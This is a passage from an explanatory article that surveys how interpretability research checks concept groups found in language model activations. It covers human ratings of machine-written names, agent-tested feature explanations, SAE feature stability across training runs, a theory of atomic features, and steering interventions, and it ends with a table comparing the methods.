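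A list of known categories works better as a check for omissions. For each category, one can find the group that matches it best and ignore the other groups. A search that misses countries, months and animals does poorly on this check, which doesn't penalize extra or overlapping groups.

### Names that people can confirm

For groups that aren't on any list, people can judge whether the members have something in common. The danger is that a language model can write a fluent name for almost anything. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a library of 33,732 concepts that the company Guide Labs built to train a language model.

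Most of the library came from clustering. A language model wrote nearly 14 million short tags for passages of text, and k-means sorted the tags' embeddings into 80,000 clusters. Another language model rated the clusters for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It then named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates. The vectors came from a separate sentence-embedding model, so the study is evidence about machine-written names for clusters, not about the internal activations of the language model trained on them.

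In the first phase, nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts, without the machine's names. The words on each list were the ones with the highest lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how many times more common word w is in texts about concept c than in all texts. The participants wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of their ratings a 4 or 5, 27% a 3, and 17% a 1 or 2. All the lists came from concepts that had already passed the coherence filter, so a typical cluster would probably do worse. There were no lists from random groups to show how often people see a concept in noise.

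In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know who or what had written each name, and nobody rated names they had written themselves.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Machine | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 |
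| Generic filler (eight ratings) | 1.62 |

Participants gave the wrong names low scores, so they weren't accepting every plausible phrase. The machine's names also outscored human names by more on clear word lists (about 0.5 points) than on unclear ones (0.2), as one would expect if the machine's names described something real. The result supports using machine naming to label groups that people can recognise, but 34 concepts are a small sample of the library.

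### Agents that test their own explanations

A name is more convincing if someone has tried to prove it wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that does this for SAE features. An AI agent proposes an explanation, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It scores the explanation on seven measures, revises it where it scored poorly, then repeats.

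The initial explanation for one feature in a Gemma 2 model was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that it responded to informal French. For another feature, explanations about code and equations did about as well as ones about medical research, so the agent reported that the feature had several meanings.

A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the loop could add four revised explanations to one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that the method can correct a wrong name.

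The system can also search for features, but the user first names a category, such as "Spanish". The system then finds features that fire more on Spanish prompts than on others. This helps locate a known category, but it would not reveal an unknown one.

A feature can have a name that passes automated tests but no stable basis in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some features' explanations still scored highly at predicting when the features would fire, because the input text itself contains patterns.

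### Predicting new members

Suppose that 20 words lie near a plane and all seem to be birds. If the group is real, other birds should lie near the same plane and other animals should not. Appapogu and colleagues call these two requirements completeness and exclusivity. They correspond to recall and precision, so an F1 score can combine them. If the unused words include 50 birds, and 30 of the 40 words that fall near the plane are birds, then

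F1 = 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 10 + 20) = 0.67

where 10 is the number of wrong words accepted and 20 the number of birds missed.

Checking whether a plane fitted to a group fits new members better than it fits outsiders can test the group's linear form as well as its meaning. A naming study can't test the form, because people could correctly name a round cluster of birds even though a plane fitted to that cluster would not describe new birds well. The choice of outsiders matters, since telling birds from mammals is much harder than telling birds from vehicles.

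The test depends on the name being right. If a group named "birds" really contains flying animals, penguins will be far from the plane and bats close to it, so a real group will appear to fail. The researcher can rename the group "flying animals", but then has to test the new name on words that weren't used to correct it.

### Finding the same groups again

If a group is part of the model's structure, a second search should find it too. This test requires no list of known categories, so it doesn't penalise a method for finding new ones. But consistent results can still be wrong. PCA, for example, gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, whether or not they mean anything.

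Whether an SAE feature reappears when training is repeated depends on the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the second group to about 8%, where it levelled off. On the GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so checking stability revealed a problem that was not apparent from the automated names.

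The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to pieces of words, capital letters and punctuation. Discarding them would therefore remove many features of little semantic interest, but could also remove rare categories.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with ones trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. Two features counted as a match if a one-to-one matching paired them and their cosine was at least 0.7, both in the directions that read the activation and in those that rebuild it. In one type of SAE, 2% of features matched after training on 5 million activations and 29% after training on 50 million, even though the SAEs trained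 on less data rebuilt the activations nearly as well.

A looser criterion would have hidden the difference. With 5 million activations, both kinds of direction gave the same partner for 67% of features, but that partner need not have the same meaning as the feature. In another type of SAE, the partner of a feature for medical topics responded to mathematical expressions and code.

### A theory of atomic features

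Unstable features might mean that a model has no single correct set of concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that such a set may exist and that SAEs recover part of it. The theory assumes that representations are weighted sums of directions (the linear representation hypothesis) and that at most K of these "atomic" directions are active for any text.

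They prove that these directions are unique under strong assumptions. The sum has to be exact, with no noise and never more than K active atoms. Every combination of K atoms has to occur, with enough variety in their strengths. Finally, there must be a fixed γ > 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where the columns of A are the atomic directions. This condition, the lower restricted isometry property, means that small sets of directions never come close to cancelling out.

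Any other exact description that satisfies the same condition is then less economical. Either it has at least as many directions and uses at least as many at once, or it has fewer directions but needs at least 2K of them for some texts.

In Bushnaq's example of a thousand animals in 50 dimensions, suppose each activation contains one animal. Then K = 1, and the theorem's unique solution is the thousand animal directions. The description with 50 attributes is also exact, but it can need 50 strengths at once instead of one. The theorem therefore identifies the sparser description, though the model may still use both.

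The requirement that every combination occurs is also hard to meet. For example, a single noun is not both singular and plural. The requirement is more plausible for embeddings of whole texts, which can mention many things, than for activations at single tokens.

### Testing the theory

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with m features and close to the lowest possible error still recovers the common ones, provided that the atoms overlap in a sufficiently varied way. The guarantee covers every atom i whose frequency satisfies

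pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common and C is a constant. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

They tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with about 90 million texts and SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of Gemini's features and 69% of Nemotron's had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. In the 32,768-feature SAEs, the shares were lower, at 48% and 39%. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because the closest of 131,072 random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

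SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With PCA, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%. One of the five collections contained the other four, so part of the agreement comes from shared data.

The third test used three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, Peng and colleagues used half of the labelled examples to choose the best feature and its threshold, then measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest in one of the two largest SAEs, so larger SAEs learned narrow categories without losing the broad ones. The continent result held only when the text included the question "what continent is [city] in", so it depends on the prompt as well as the model.

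The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear as an SAE grows and return at a larger size. The feature for words beginning with "a" did this, but not when the smaller SAEs could use as many features at once as the largest ones, so the limit on active features was probably the main cause.

The SAEs can also suggest hierarchies without labels. Peng and colleagues linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent usually fired when the child did but also fired on many other texts. This gave 114,762 links, including food → potatoes → hash browns and music → jazz → John Coltrane. They selected the clearest examples by hand, so the share of meaningful links is unknown. The links are based only on when features fire, so they are not evidence that the concepts lie on a line or in a small subspace.

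### Stable subspaces and unstable features

Peng and colleagues also varied the random starting weights. In Gemini, 87% of features had a match when the SAE had 4,096 features, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768, although the number of matched features rose from 3,564 to 17,856. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a large stable set and an unstable one, and common features were more likely to be stable. In both studies, SAEs recovered some features reliably, but one cannot assume that any particular feature is among them.

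Peng and colleagues say the unstable features may be mixtures of atoms, which a large enough SAE with the right number of active features should separate. Gerasimov and colleagues instead suggest that many come from a shared subspace in which each SAE learns its own directions, as in their planted plane.

For example, suppose two SAEs each cover the circle of months with three features 120 degrees apart, and one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other. The best match for any feature has a cosine of only 0.5, so all six features count as unstable, even though both sets span the same plane. A search for linear clusters should therefore compare whole subspaces between runs, as well as single features.

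Gerasimov and colleagues' evidence for shared subspaces in GPT-2 is much coarser than this. The unstable features from one SAE spanned a space that also captured those from other SAEs well, but its effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's, or several hundred dimensions. That is far too many to identify a small group such as the months.

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence than agreement between runs. Directions in two vector spaces can't be compared directly, so Peng and colleagues compared when features fired in Gemini and Nemotron. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each SAE had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Two models can also agree because they learned from similar text, so a match doesn't show that either model uses the concept.

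### Changing what the model does

Intervening on a group's representation can show that the model uses it, as Engels and colleagues showed for the days of the week. Ideally, the intervention also leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and a random change of the same size has much less effect.

An intervention can succeed without showing whether a group of concepts forms a curve or fills a plane. Appapogu and colleagues steered models along a smooth curve fitted through the days or years, and this worked about as well as steering within the best flat subspaces.

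Passing an intervention test doesn't show that a set of features is the only correct one. One of Ghosh and colleagues' tests removed the features for one class and checked whether the other classes stayed intact. SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored about as well as those trained on 500 million, despite having few closely matching features. Different sets of features can evidently give similar control over a model.

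### Which methods have passed which tests

In the table, "with labels" means that a method succeeded after people used labels to supply related pairs or choose the right group. "Partly" means that the results were mixed or covered only a few examples. "Not given" means that the method's main studies did not include the test. Offset clustering fails on names because its search over all pairs in Gemma 2 2B returned mostly noise. Mixtures of factor analyzers fail on planted groups because they broke up or collapsed shapes that had been added together. Single SAE features are the only entry with a result in every column, but each feature is one direction, not a group of concepts.

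| Method | Planted groups | Known categories | Names | New members | Found again | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering offsets | Not given | With labels | Failed | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Clustering nearby vectors | Not given | Partly | Passed | With labels | Partly | Partly |
| Mixtures of factor analyzers | Failed | Not given | Partly | Not given | Not given | With labels |
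| Neighbor distance minimization | Partly | Not given | Partly | Not given | Not given | Passed |
| Single SAE features | Partly | With labels | Partly | With labels | Partly | Partly |
| SAE features grouped after training | Partly | Not given | Partly | Partly | Partly | With labels |
| SAEs that learn subspaces | Passed | With labels | Partly | Not given | Not given | With labels |
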